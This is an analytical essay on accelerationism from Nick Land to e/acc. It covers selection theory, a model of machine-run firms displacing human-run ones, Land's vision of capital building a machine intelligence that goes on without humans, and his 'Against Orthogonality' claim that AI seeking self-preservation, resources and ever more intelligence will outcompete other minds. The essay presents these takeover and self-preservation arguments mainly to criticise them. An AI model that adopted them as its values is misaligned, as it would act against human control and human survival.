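# Welcoming machine selection: from Nick Land to effective accelerationism

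## Selection among machines and markets, and two ways to judge it

Accelerationism is a family of views that people should intensify the processes of capitalism and technology instead of restraining them. Its best-known recent form, effective accelerationism (e/acc), began online in 2022 and calls for the fastest possible growth of technology and artificial intelligence. Much accelerationist writing is based on the idea that firms, machines and ideas compete, and that the ones that grow faster come to dominate without anyone having to plan the result. Some accelerationists welcome this even if it displaces human beings or human values. Many researchers who worry about catastrophe from AI accept the same idea but want to prevent the outcome. Both camps borrow from the theory of natural selection, often loosely, and make broader claims than the exact theory does.

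### The three conditions

Selection is the process by which variants that copy, grow or survive better come to make up more of a population. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled Darwin's argument down to three conditions:

- Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
- Inheritance: offspring resemble their parents.
- Differing rates of growth: some variants survive and multiply faster than others. Biologists call this differential fitness, and "fitness" here means only that rate.

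While all three conditions hold, the make-up of the population changes. As Lewontin worded it, the inheritance condition requires fitness itself to be correlated between parents and offspring. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out that this is stricter than necessary. If tall individuals have more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height then stops affecting how many offspring anyone has.

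Lewontin's conditions apply easily to markets and machines, partly because they are not stated in terms of genes. Lewontin remarks that a population would evolve in the same way if parents passed on their traits by culture. The conditions also do not require a struggle over scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they need and one divides faster, its share of the population rises. In a similar case from Godfrey-Smith, every individual splits into two, but type A does so every day and type B every second day. Although every individual has the same number of offspring, after ten days a single A has left 1,024 descendants and a single B has left 32.

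Firms loosely meet the conditions. They differ in how they organise work, they keep their routines from year to year, and some grow faster than others. But it is less clear that they reproduce. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which some individuals die off faster than others and none have offspring, and he is mostly inclined to treat this culling as only part of natural selection. Firms that grow or go bankrupt look similar. A way of running a firm is a better candidate for the thing that reproduces, since it spreads whenever a company opens a branch on the same model or a rival copies it.

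Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which uses the theory as a warning, gives web browsers as an example of selection among software. Early browsers such as Netscape Navigator showed static pages. Later ones added video, tabs and extensions, and users downloaded the ones they liked. Microsoft prevented users from removing Internet Explorer, but they switched to other browsers anyway, and Microsoft retired it in 2022. Its replacement, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so a good part of Chrome now spreads through a rival's product.

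AI systems fit these conditions even better. They vary because companies, armies and private users adapt them to different purposes. They inherit traits because developers copy a model, adjust it, or train a new one with the architecture and data that worked last time. They spread at different rates because people adopt the useful ones, though Hendrycks adds that a system that only *appears* useful can spread in the same way. Hendrycks thinks that any resemblance between one generation and the next satisfies the inheritance condition. Godfrey-Smith's stricter test requires offspring to resemble their parents more than randomly chosen individuals of different generations resemble each other. Successive models from one developer probably pass this test, but developers also borrow from one another, and the more they do so, the less distinct their lineages are.

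This process counts as selection even if people do the choosing and the selection is therefore artificial. Godfrey-Smith argues that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology, where preference and choice play a part in many "natural" cases too. The distinction still matters a good deal for control, because whoever does the choosing might choose otherwise.

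### Firms that grow at 1% and 3%

Suppose human-run and machine-run firms each account for half of an economy's output. The output of human-run firms grows at 1% a year and that of machine-run firms at 3%, compounding continuously. If each group's output starts at 1, then after t years human-run firms produce e^(0.01t) and machine-run firms produce e^(0.03t), so the human-run share of output is 1 / (1 + e^(0.02t)).

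| Years | Size of human-run firms | Size of machine-run firms | Human-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 50 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 27% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 20.1 | 12% |
| 200 | 7.4 | 403.4 | 2% |

After a century the human-run share is about 12%, though no firm has attacked another.

The two growth rates affect the share only through the gap between them. Rates of 5% and 7% would also give 12%, as would −1% and 1%, but at −1% the human-run firms would shrink to a little more than a third of their original size, whereas in the case above they nearly triple. Human-run firms can therefore lose share while growing richer or while being ruined, and much depends on whether the two kinds of firm need the same scarce resources. If a shortage of land or energy held total output at its starting level, a 12% share would mean that human-run firms produced about three-quarters less than they did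 at the start.

"Human-run" does not mean "human-owned", either. The table would be the same if people held every share in the machine-run firms and lived off the dividends.

The growth rates may also change. Godfrey-Smith notes that models of this kind assume fixed schedules of survival and reproduction as the population grows, and he reads the three-condition recipe as true only with other things equal. Other things may not stay equal for a century. Human-run firms might copy whatever makes the machine-run ones grow faster (in which case many of them would stop being human-run, and the human share would fall sooner). Or customers might start to pay extra for human service once it became rare. Rarity is also an advantage in some plants, which reject pollen that carries their own variant of a self-sterility gene. Lewontin reports that the variants always settle at equal frequencies, so none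 takes over.

A variant's growth rate also depends on its environment. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman's group on strands of RNA that replicate with the help of an enzyme. With a chemical inhibitor present, the ordinary strand took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the inhibitor, both took 1.0 minutes.

### Prediction, inevitability and endorsement

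Writers on this subject often run together three claims about a process like the one in the table:

- Prediction: it will happen.
- Inevitability: nobody can stop it.
- Endorsement: it is good, or people should hasten it.

The example supports the prediction, and only for as long as the growth rates hold. It lends nothing to the other two.

To call this outcome inevitable is to claim that no one can change the growth rates. In the example, a government could easily do so with a tax. If the tax took two percentage points off the growth of machine-run firms from year 50, the human-run share would stay at 27%. But the same selection can operate between countries. If one country holds all its firms to 1% growth and an equally large neighbour lets its firms grow at 3%, the cautious country has 12% of their joint output after a century. Lewontin points out that the three conditions apply to whole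 populations as well as to individuals.

This seems to me the best argument for inevitability because it explains why one government's good intentions may not be enough.

It depends, though, on no agreement or authority binding all the competitors at once. Hendrycks thinks such coordination would have to be unprecedented, but he allows that it could thwart selection.

The faster grower at the lower level does not always win in nature, either. In one strain of the fungus *Aspergillus*, a mutant particle suppresses the normal kind and multiplies at its expense inside the organism. But fungi that carry only the mutant die, so selection between fungi works against selection within them, and both kinds of particle persist.

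Endorsing selection requires a further premise about value, for instance that whatever grows fastest is therefore best. Another of Lewontin's cases shows why that premise needs its own argument. He counts tumours as natural selection among cells, in which certain cells reproduce very rapidly, compete with the normal ones and finally crowd them out. A doctor may predict this correctly, and nobody concludes that the tumour deserves to win. Chemotherapy, as Lewontin describes it, lowers the relative fitness of the dividing cells, so people are deliberately changing the growth rates. An accelerationist can fairly answer that a growing economy produces things of value and a tumour does not, but this answer relies on a claim about value, not on selection.

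Endorsing machine selection is also in tension with calling it inevitable. Anyone who urges others to hasten a process assumes that human decisions affect its speed, and decisions that can speed up a process can usually slow it down. An accelerationist can consistently hold that the outcome is fixed and only its timing is open, but then needs to explain why sooner is better.

### Where the word comes from

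"Accelerationism" began as a term of criticism. The noun appears in Roger Zelazny's 1967 novel *Lord of Light*, but its political use began with the British critical theorist Benjamin Noys, who took part in the blog debates of the late 2000s. According to *Accelerated Times?*, published by his employer, the University of Chichester, he first defined the term in his 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative*. He was criticising French thinkers of the 1970s (Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, Jean-François Lyotard, Jean Baudrillard) who, as he read them, hoped to break through capitalism by radicalising it. *Escape Velocities* (Alex Williams, 2013) quotes his summary of their attitude as "the worse the better". By June 2010 the blog Marginal Utility (2010) was recommending the word as a name for a variant of the old Marxist idea of heightening the contradictions.

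Others then adopted the label. In 2013 Williams and Nick Srnicek published a manifesto for what became left accelerationism, which proposes to take over the existing machinery of finance, production and logistics for post-capitalist ends. Left accelerationists do not expect the market to bring about post-capitalism on its own. Williams holds that technological change cannot transform society without political action. He faults Nick Land, the British philosopher who in the 1990s pictured capital as an intelligence that builds itself, for leaving everything to capital.

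The violent far right uses "accelerationism" in yet another sense. Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast* (2023), a blogger's history of the term, dates the rise of this use to the late 2010s. White supremacists who call themselves accelerationists want to intensify social conflict, including through terrorism, until the existing order collapses. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) compares them with the far-right groups that used violence in 1970s Italy to destabilise the state and encourage authoritarian solutions.

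The strand that runs from Land to e/acc shares its name and some of its reading with the other two strands. Its writers want capitalism and technology to speed up, and they expect this acceleration to bring about the change they want without a post-capitalist programme or a campaign of violence. Noys describes e/acc as accelerationism reappearing in the upper levels of the corporate world, with ideas borrowed from Land and science fiction.

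### Seven texts, 1993 to 2023

The dispute over machine selection spans seven texts or groups of texts. They belong together because each starts from competition or growth and several are directly connected. Scott Alexander answers Land, the e/acc notes draw on Jeremy England's physics, and Hendrycks bases a warning on premises that accelerationists share.

- From 1993: Nick Land's essays of the 1990s, a mixture of French philosophy, cybernetics and cyberpunk fiction.
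- 2010s: Land's later essays, in which selection becomes the source of value.
- From 2013: the physicist Jeremy England's papers on how matter driven by an outside energy source absorbs and dissipates that energy.
- 2014: "Meditations on Moloch", an essay on destructive competition by the blogger Scott Alexander.
- 2022: the founding notes of effective accelerationism.
- March 2023: Hendrycks's paper on natural selection and AI.
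- October 2023: "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

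## Nick Land in the 1990s: capital as an intelligence that builds itself

Nick Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick until 1998. In three essays from the early 1990s, he described capitalism as the early life of a machine intelligence. "Circuitries" (1992) sets out a theory of feedback, and "Machinic Desire" (1993) applies it to markets and money. "Meltdown", which Land gave as a talk at Warwick in May 1994 and published in 1997, uses the theory to tell a history of the world that ends without human beings. All three essays are in *Fanged Noumena*, his collected writings from 1987 to 2007.

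Two years after *Machinic Desire*, Land and the theorist Sadie Plant formally set up the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a group at the University of Warwick that mixed philosophy with cyberpunk. The university ejected it from the philosophy department in 1997, according to Urbanomic, the publisher of Land's collected writings.

### Commerce, machines and brakes

The process begins, as Land tells it in *Meltdown*, when Renaissance methods of calculation and ocean-going ships combine with growing trade. He calls the result a "technocapital singularity". Technocapital is his word for markets and technology seen as one self-reinforcing process, and a singularity here is a point at which change becomes too fast for anyone to predict or control. In ordinary words, the argument goes like this:

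1. Commerce pays for technology.
2. Technology speeds up commerce, so the next round starts with more money and better tools.
3. Wages are a cost, so firms replace human work with machines. Workers move from pedals and levers to production lines, and then to computer systems that record and exploit their smallest adjustments.
4. Thinking is also work, so firms eventually automate that too. Markets, in Land's phrase, "learn to manufacture intelligence".
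5. Governments, families, religions and moral codes slow the process down, but it wears them away.
6. Human beings themselves finally become an obstacle, and the process goes on without them.

The first three steps are a fair sketch of industrial history that many people who have never read Land would accept. The fourth was a forecast, and it has held up well. In "Meltdown" Land contrasted AI built from hand-written rules and databases, which he expected to advance slowly, with "connectionist" AI, or networks of simple units that learn. He expected connectionist AI to spread quickly and behave in ways that its builders' theories could not predict. Firms now sell such networks, and the builders do have trouble predicting what they will do.

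Step 5 has a much patchier record. Land lists political orders that world trade has outlived: the Holy Roman Empire, Napoleon's Continental System, the German Second and Third Reichs, and the Soviet bloc. He thinks that commerce escaped its owners' control in the late nineteenth century, that fascism and social democracy both tried to regain that control, and that both kinds of government entered irreversible crisis in the 1980s. He thinks advertising has the same effect in private life by making everything public, traditional or charitable look dowdy.

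But states outlasted those empires, and modern ones tax and regulate far more than the Holy Roman Empire could. In his 1995 essay "Meat", Land imagined an America in which Coke and Pepsi had replaced the two main parties and the state's share of the economy had fallen below 5%. No rich country has come close to that share. "Meltdown" also describes China's Special Economic Zones as places where markets were dissolving central direction, but China then grew for decades under a ruling party that kept a firm grip on power. Williams adds that the deregulation of the Thatcher and Reagan years coexisted easily with a revival of family and religious values.

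The other steps are not enough to establish step 6. Even if firms automate most thinking, Land still has to explain why owners, voters and governments would lose the power to keep machines working for them, and his explanation relies on feedback.

### Thermostats and runaway circuits

A system has feedback when its output returns as an input. In negative feedback, the returning signal opposes changes in the system. A thermostat, for example, switches the heating on when a room cools and off when it warms, so the temperature stays near one value. In positive feedback, the signal reinforces changes, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

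Positive feedback produces runaway growth only if each round of the loop returns more than went into it. Suppose an extra £100 of trade lets firms buy tools that bring in another £50 the next year, and this £50 brings in £25 the year after. The extra trade dies out after adding up to about £200. If every £100 brings in £150 instead, the extra trade in the tenth year after the start is about £5,767. Land says the loop between trade and technology returns more than went into it, but he does not estimate how much more.

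In "Circuitries" Land complains that Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), and his successors treated runaway as a malfunction. He quotes one of them, Kenneth Sayre, who held that unchecked positive feedback eventually destroys the system. Land agrees that some circuits burn out this way, which he calls short-range runaway, but he thinks others survive by redesigning themselves, which he calls long-range runaway. A speculative bubble would be an example of the short-range kind, since prices rise because they are rising, and then collapse. In the long-range kind, each round changes the machinery that runs the next. Trade pays for ships, then steam engines, then computers, and the system growing in 1990 hardly resembles the one growing in 1600.

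This distinction is real and probably the best idea in the three essays. But it leaves open which kind of circuit capitalism is, because a loop that has redesigned itself several times may still run short of energy, customers or ideas.

"Meltdown" lists ten thresholds at which history speeds up: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The gaps between them halve each time, from 256 years to 1, so the series converges on 2012. In their introduction to *Fanged Noumena*, the collection that includes the essay, editors Robin Mackay and Ray Brassier give 2012 as the year in which Land's circuit reaches infinite density.

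Ordinary compound growth never does this. Something that grows at a fixed percentage doubles at regular intervals and stays finite for ever. To double at each of Land's thresholds, a quantity would have to follow

x(t) = C / (2012 − t),

where C is a constant. Its growth rate is 1 / (2012 − t) a year, and that rate itself rises without limit: about 0.2% in 1500, 6% in 1996 and 33% in 2009. (Land calls his curve "logistic", but a logistic curve in the usual sense flattens out.) He does not say what x measures. If it was the size of the world economy, the curve failed badly, because the world economy shrank in 2009. If it was something else, nobody can check. The passage at least shows how much the argument needs. Growth that merely compounds gives people time to respond, and Land's claim that politics cannot keep up requires the growth rate itself to keep rising.

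### Desire without a person

Land took much of his vocabulary from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) by the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. They describe societies as tying people, goods and desires to fixed places and roles. Capitalism loosens these ties, a process they call deterritorialisation. A peasant bound to a village becomes a worker who can sell labour anywhere, and wealth once locked in land becomes money that can move. But capitalism also ties people again to the nation or the family, which they call reterritorialisation.

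Land's later restatement, *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, maps this pair directly on to feedback. Negative feedback keeps things in their place, and positive feedback is deterritorialisation. The mapping makes the theory simpler and more one-sided. Deleuze and Guattari thought capitalism loosens things and ties them down at the same time, and Williams notes that they advised caution about pushing the loosening too far. Land treats the loosening as what capitalism really is and the tying down as resistance to it.

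Land also took over Deleuze and Guattari's account of desire as an impersonal, productive process that runs through people and connects them to other things. They contrast this with Freud, who on their reading confines desire to the individual and the family, where people want what they lack. In "Machinic Desire", Land uses their account to explain greed without attributing it to greedy people. An investor who tries to double $10 billion has no personal use for the second $10 billion. Land calls such a person a servo-mechanism, a part that serves a control system, and says that wanting more is simply what it is like to be connected to a positive feedback loop.

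Land broke with Deleuze and Guattari over machines. They had remarked that the abstract rules of capitalism were no mere technical machine, "not even an automatic or cybernetic machine". In "Circuitries" Land dismisses this as "preposterous humanism". He sees capitalism as a cybernetic system, though a trivial one compared with what it will produce.

### An invasion from the future

Land's most famous claim, from "Machinic Desire", is that what people see as the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent ...", which has to build itself from its enemy's resources. The enemy is humanity, and the resources are human money, labour and desire.

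Taken literally, this means that a finished machine intelligence in the future causes the events that lead to its own construction. Much in the texts suggests this reading. "Circuitries" describes schizophrenics as infiltrators from the future, refers to inverted causality and closes by asking how it would feel to be smuggled back from the future in human disguise. In "Machinic Desire", Land says that AI will not arrive in a laboratory, because it is already waiting in the future and drawing people towards it.

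Land offers no mechanism by which a future could arrange its own causes, and no observation would distinguish this from ordinary causation. If one future can do it, others presumably can too, including one in which people keep control. Land would then have to explain why the machine future wins, and that explanation would have to be an ordinary argument about trade, technology and power.

Land has a philosophical defence. Deleuze calls something "virtual" if it is real but not actual, as a glass's tendency to break is real before the glass breaks. Land says that the end state is at work virtually throughout the process, and he rejects both mechanical and purposive explanations of it. On this account, the future acts on the present only as a tendency does. But a tendency can go unrealised, just as a fragile glass may never break.

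There are at least two ways to read Land without the backward causation and still keep much of his thought. *Spike Art Magazine* takes roughly this approach, arguing that readers need not literally believe in an evil agent from the future to find his ideas relevant.

One way to explain the development of machine intelligence is to treat it as a destination. If many paths lead there because cheaper thinking is profitable almost everywhere, it becomes convenient to explain particular steps by where they lead. But a geographer can predict that a river will reach the sea without supposing that the sea pulls it. Land compares desire to a river's search for the sea in his 1993 essay "Making It with Death".

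The other is to notice that beliefs about the future affect the present. Investors pay today for profits they expect in ten years. Credit lets a firm spend money it has not yet earned, and Land describes prices as introducing the future "as an abstract magnitude". The CCRU later coined the word "hyperstition" for fictions that help make themselves real. A company that builds a data centre because it expects powerful AI makes powerful AI more likely. This is ordinary causation, since the expectation comes before the data centre.

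Both versions are sensible, but neither makes the outcome certain, since people can dam rivers and investors are often wrong. Only the literal reading guarantees the ending, because in it the ending has already happened. Much of the essays' force comes from moving between the sensible and literal readings, which combines the plausibility of the argument about expectations with the certainty of time travel.

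### How far it is a selection argument

Feedback and selection overlap, but neither requires the other in the form Land uses. Money in a savings account grows by positive feedback because interest earns interest, but it doesn't compete with anything. Selection needs a population of variants that meets Lewontin's three conditions. In the example of firms growing at 1% and 3%, each group grows by feedback, and selection is the change in the two groups' shares.

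Most of Land's argument concerns a single loop, not a population that selection could act on. He does use selection in "Machinic Desire", where he borrows a theory of the origin of life from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith. The theory tries to explain how DNA arose, since DNA seems too complex to have appeared without natural selection, yet selection seems to require something like DNA. Cairns-Smith suggested that crystals in primitive clay varied and underwent selection first. They happened to assemble components of DNA, which copied themselves better than the crystals did and eventually no longer needed the clay. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that a comparable change is now under way in how information passes between generations. Land takes the analogy further and treats human beings as the clay. In his version, capital uses people to build machine replicators,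 which then take over.

The story shows that a takeover can happen without anyone intending it, but does little to show that one will, since it rests on a single hypothesis about chemistry billions of years ago. Land also never says what the competing variants of capital are, how they pass on their traits or how quickly each spreads. He comes closest in "Meltdown", where he says that "hot" cultures, which innovate and adapt, always destroy and recycle "cold" ones.

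This matters for his claim that nobody can stop the process. A single feedback loop can be easy to stop, for example by unplugging a microphone. The stronger argument for inevitability, about the cautious country and its faster neighbour, depends on there being rivals. Land sketches it in "Meltdown", where he writes that capital is becoming mobile enough to leave the rich countries and that trying to protect themselves with trade barriers will only hasten their decline. This describes places competing for investment, but only in a few sentences of an essay about something else. In his later essays, Land makes selection central to his argument and draws claims about value from it.

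### Argument and theory-fiction

Mackay and Brassier call these texts "theory-fictions", meaning philosophy written partly as science fiction. Land begins "Machinic Desire" with the interview scene from *Blade Runner*, in which a company tests an employee to see whether he is an artificial human. Land treats the artificial humans as the heroes. "Meltdown" consists of short present-tense fragments, some about economics and some set in a ruined Los Angeles. Its "Turing cops", who police machine intelligence, come from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. Kritik Bakis' profile *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* describes Land standing to deliver "Meltdown" in a soft, halting voice, and two years later lying on the floor at a conference to recite cut-up poetry while jungle music played.

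Land still makes claims that could be true or false: that some runaway systems redesign themselves, that firms automate labour because wages are costs, that learning networks will escape their designers' understanding, and that control by human owners is becoming nominal. The backward causation and the street scenes dramatise these claims and make the outcome feel close, but do not support them.

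Land's later *Quick-and-Dirty Introduction* keeps much of the argument without the fiction. It uses a thermostat and a steam-engine governor to explain negative feedback, and describes modernity as a circuit in which commerce and industry excite each other. It is easy to follow, but it drops the invasion from the future and, with it, almost any reason to expect a particular date or ending.

Williams doubts that the 1990s essays can count as argument at all. He says theory becomes a stimulant for Land, giving readers a feeling of what capital is like without having to match any truth outside itself. That is harsh on "Circuitries", because its distinction between kinds of runaway can be right or wrong, but it seems fair to much of "Meltdown".

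### From prediction to welcome

Near the end of "Machinic Desire", Land argues that markets are the intelligence of the productive system. Removing them to save the economy would be like freeing a worker from false beliefs by cutting out the cortex, and would leave "a radically dysfunctional wreck". He concludes that revolution must instead press for ever more marketisation of whatever is breaking up society.

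The conclusion does not follow. If abolishing markets would wreck production, that is a reason to keep them, but not a reason against taxing, regulating or slowing them, and most governments do some of each. Land's argument works only if every limit on markets is a step towards abolishing them.

A few lines later he adds that the forces of production are "going for the revolution on their own", so it is unclear why anyone should push for more marketisation.

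Land's earlier work helps explain why he wanted capitalism to dissolve social bonds. Mackay and Brassier, introducing *Fanged Noumena*, describe an essay first published in the winter of 1988–89 in which Land argued that capitalism partly dissolves the bonds of tribe and nation through trade and then restores them. His model was apartheid, which drew workers into the labour market while keeping them at a physical distance. For Land, revolution meant removing the limits on this dissolution so that it would also destroy nationalism, racism and patriarchy, which gave people a clear reason to want it. By "Machinic Desire" he still wants the dissolution, but he no longer names anyone who would benefit.

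"Meltdown" contains something like a replacement argument. Land writes that only someone at least partly insulated from an infection can evaluate it, and that otherwise the only standard left is how well the virus spreads. Applied to capital, the argument is that capitalism has already shaped everyone's desires, so nobody is far enough outside it to judge it.

Someone with influenza can still judge that influenza is bad. To judge a process, a person needs some standards that it has not yet changed, but does not need to stand outside it. If nobody could judge the process, nobody could call it good either, and Land's evident enthusiasm would be only another of its effects. He seems almost to accept this in his later introduction, where he says that the process has no purpose except its own growth, and that criticising it would be a mistake because it is itself the criticism. That may describe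 a mood, but it gives a reader who likes human beings no reason to welcome the process.

### Gadgets, buyers and the meaning of "intelligence"

Williams wrote in 2013 that Land's vision had suited the 1990s but no longer matched the world. Capitalism was supposed to dissolve the human being, but it had produced slightly better consumer gadgets, along with political inertia, cultural stagnation and ecological damage. Land expected technology to erase the individual user, but new technology had become more personal and was designed around that user. Williams accused Land of confusing speed with acceleration, arguing that capitalism moves fast but always within the same rules, and never reaches anything really new.

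Land replies in the *Quick-and-Dirty Introduction* that whatever consistently accelerates society "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital". This makes his thesis true by definition. Stagnant firms no longer count against it, because they accelerate nothing and so are not capital in his sense. But the thesis then no longer predicts what actual firms and markets will do, and those predictions made it interesting.

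Land now has a better reply to Williams. In 2025 and 2026 a handful of American technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and equipment, largely for AI. Private firms were paying for the technology that Land said they would pay for, on a scale that is hard to reconcile with the idea that capital produces only marginal gadgets. This seriously weakens Williams's claim that capital had run dry as a source of innovation. It also helps explain technology billionaires' interest in Land, which d'Ancona reports in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*.

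The spending only shows that commerce pays for technology, which was step 1. Whether the technology then speeds up commerce enough to pay for the next round depends on the returns, and high investment doesn't guarantee those, since bubbles also attract enormous investment. Williams's complaint about personal technology also still applies, since many people use AI as a helpful assistant that follows their instructions.

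He also reports the philosopher Reza Negarestani's objection that computation cannot fully capture nature. Computers work in separate steps and round off their measurements, while natural processes are continuous, and in complex systems tiny rounding errors grow into large differences. This may well be true, but it does little to weaken Land's argument, because a machine can replace workers or outbid human firms without a perfect model of nature, which human brains do not have either.

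A more basic worry is that capital depends on people who want things and can pay for them. Firms that replace their workers cut costs, but they also cut the wages that customers spend. Land acknowledges this tension in "Meltdown", where every firm wants lavish consumers and the system as a whole needs cheap workers. He answers the worry about desire by arguing that money and advertising keep reshaping what people want, so human desires are not an independent foundation. He is right that firms change what people want, but they still depend on customers wanting things.

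In principle the loop could do without consumers. A machine-run mine could sell ore to a machine-run chip factory, which sells chips to a power company, which sells electricity to both, each buying only to expand. But today people, or institutions that answer to them, own the companies and invest because they expect to spend or control the proceeds. Land calls mass shareholding "vacuously nominal" as a form of control. That is a reasonable description of a pensioner with a few shares, but much less so of a founder with a majority of the votes or a government that can enforce its laws.

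Land's own images conflict on whether capital will preserve humanity. The later introduction calls mankind capital's "temporary host", but "Meltdown" says that intelligent infections look after their hosts. A parasite can survive the loss of its host only if it has another one, and Land never describes the moment when machines become able to mine, build, repair and buy without people. His conclusion that nothing human survives depends most on that step.

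Land says that markets are intelligent, and critics may reasonably call this a metaphor. If solving problems is enough for intelligence, markets have some, since prices gather information that no single person has and a shortage sets thousands of people looking for a substitute. But markets have no single goal. Each firm seeks its own profit, often at the expense of others, and calling the overall result the aim of "capital" adds a purpose that none of the participants need share.

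Williams reports a related objection from Brassier, one of Land's editors. If thinking is merely one of the differences that make up reality, as Land's philosophy implies, everything thinks a little. Capital would then be intelligent in the same sense as a thunderstorm, and calling it intelligent would no longer be interesting.

Most of Land's forecast does not depend on the metaphor of capital as an intelligence. The claim that markets manufacture intelligence is now close to a literal description of what AI companies do, and it is enough to raise the question of whether machines will displace people. Land needs the stronger claim, that markets are themselves an intelligence, to argue that something is using us to build itself.

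## Nick Land's later essays: selection as the source of value

In the 2010s Land wrote mostly for his blog, *Outside in*, and a publisher has since collected the posts as *Xenosystems*. Many of them address neoreaction, a loose online movement hostile to democracy and to the idea of political progress. In his essays of the 1990s, Land had described capital as a single loop that builds itself, and had said little about rivals. In the blog posts he bases his argument on competition instead. He argues that selection has produced everything worth having, and that it will eventually favour minds that use their intelligence to become more intelligent.

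He makes the claim about value in "Hell-Baked" and the claim about minds in "Against Orthogonality". "Pythia Unbound" and a companion post, "Will-to-Think", are about whether people should welcome such a mind.

### Everything of value has been built in Hell

Social Darwinism usually means the nineteenth-century habit of applying "survival of the fittest" to human society, often as a reason to leave the poor to their fate. In "Hell-Baked" Land accepts the label for neoreaction and gives it a wider meaning: "the proposition that Darwinian processes have no limits relative to us". His argument runs like this:

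1. Natural selection produced human beings, including their ability to judge and to care about things.
2. So nobody has a standpoint outside selection from which to judge it.
3. Selection works by elimination. Most variants died early or left no descendants, and the things people value are what remained. In Land's words, "everything of value has been built in Hell".
4. Where selection relaxes, the things it built decay.
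5. So sparing people or societies from selection ruins whatever was valuable in them.

Step 1 is roughly right as biology, although chance also played a part. Step 2 doesn't follow from it, because people can use their evolved sense of fairness to judge evolution unfair. Step 2 also repeats the mistake about infection that Land made in "Meltdown".

The third step is true of bodies but much less true of most things people have made. A composer who tries ten endings and throws nine away is varying and selecting, but nobody dies. Land partly accepts this when he writes about science. He thinks experiments matter because they eliminate bad theories, and he calls experiments that cannot do this "imperfect recollections of the primordial battlefield". But experiments eliminate theories without killing the theorists. If that can produce physics, then at least some valuable things come from filtering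 that kills no one.

Step 4 has the best evidence. Fish that live in dark caves for many generations lose their sight, and harmful mutations build up in any population where their carriers have as many offspring as everyone else. But these changes are slow. If relaxed selection reduced some ability by 0.1% each generation, a population would lose about 1% of it in ten generations, or about 250 years. In that time, people can compensate with tools such as spectacles.

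Land's theory also makes the word "decay" hard to use. A blind fish in a dark cave is no less fit than a sighted one, and may be fitter, since eyes use energy. Anyone who calls the loss of sight decay must value sight for a reason other than fitness. Land does have such reasons. In a post called "Morality" he says that if people can haul themselves out of their default biological condition, "that's a good thing".

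Even if step 4 were entirely true, step 5 would require selection to stop whenever suffering does. Land writes that "Malthusian relaxation is the whole of mercy". Thomas Malthus thought that populations grow until they reach the limit of their food supply, so for Land mercy is only the period when there is food to spare. But selection can happen without scarcity, as it did among the bacteria with broth to spare. A rich and kind society in which some families are larger than others is still under selection, which may favour quite different traits than it would in a starving society.

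Selection also produced the tapeworm and the malaria parasite, with just as much carnage, and almost nobody values them. So even if every valuable thing came through selection, that can't be what makes it valuable.

### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

In "Against Orthogonality" Land turns from what selection has produced to what it will produce next. He argues against a thesis about AI and goals that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) sets out in *The Superintelligent Will*. Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as two axes along which possible agents can vary freely, so that more or less any level of intelligence "could in principle be combined with more or ...". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. His examples of possible final goals for a very intelligent machine include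 counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the decimals of pi forever and making as many paperclips as possible.

Bostrom places some limits on the thesis. A very simple system may not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about what is logically possible, and he says in a footnote that it doesn't imply that a given goal would be easy to build into a machine.

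The thesis also leaves open whether some goals are irrational in a richer sense. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday, and so prefers agony on a Tuesday to a mild ache on a Wednesday. This preference may be irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning how to move all his pain to Tuesdays.

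Bostrom also claims that survival, more resources and clearer thinking usually help an intelligent agent achieve its final goal, whatever that goal is. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had called such aims "basic drives", and they are now often called Omohundro drives. Bostrom treats them only as means to the final goal. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips will want steel and electricity because it needs them to make paperclips.

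### "Against Orthogonality"

Land accepts the Omohundro drives and promotes them from means to ends:

1. Almost any goal requires an agent to pursue the Omohundro drives. Land lists self-preservation, efficiency, resource acquisition and creativity.
2. In nature, every final goal began as a means to something else. In Land's words, "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value."
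3. So the Omohundro drives are the only real purposes there are.
4. Greater intelligence serves all of them. An AI that uses its intelligence to improve its intelligence will therefore outcompete one that is bound to some other goal.
5. So competition among minds ends with intelligence that seeks more intelligence.

Land thinks that saying such an AI would end humanity is no objection. He is right that an unpleasant conclusion can be true.

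Hypertrophy means overgrowth. Curiosity, for example, presumably helped our ancestors find food and avoid danger, then grew until some people spent their lives on number theory. The blogger Malcolm Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, thinks Land may well be right about this. But he objects to Land's further claim that searching outside nature for purposes has no prospect of success, because it rules out God by assumption. Pollack says Land can believe this claim but can't know that it's true.

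Land's argument has a problem even for readers who agree with him that nature is all there is. If final goals arise when means grow beyond their original purpose, then nature has produced many final goals, including number theory, which mathematicians now pursue for its own sake. Step 2 therefore counts against step 3, because it explains how a creature can come to have final goals other than the Omohundro drives.

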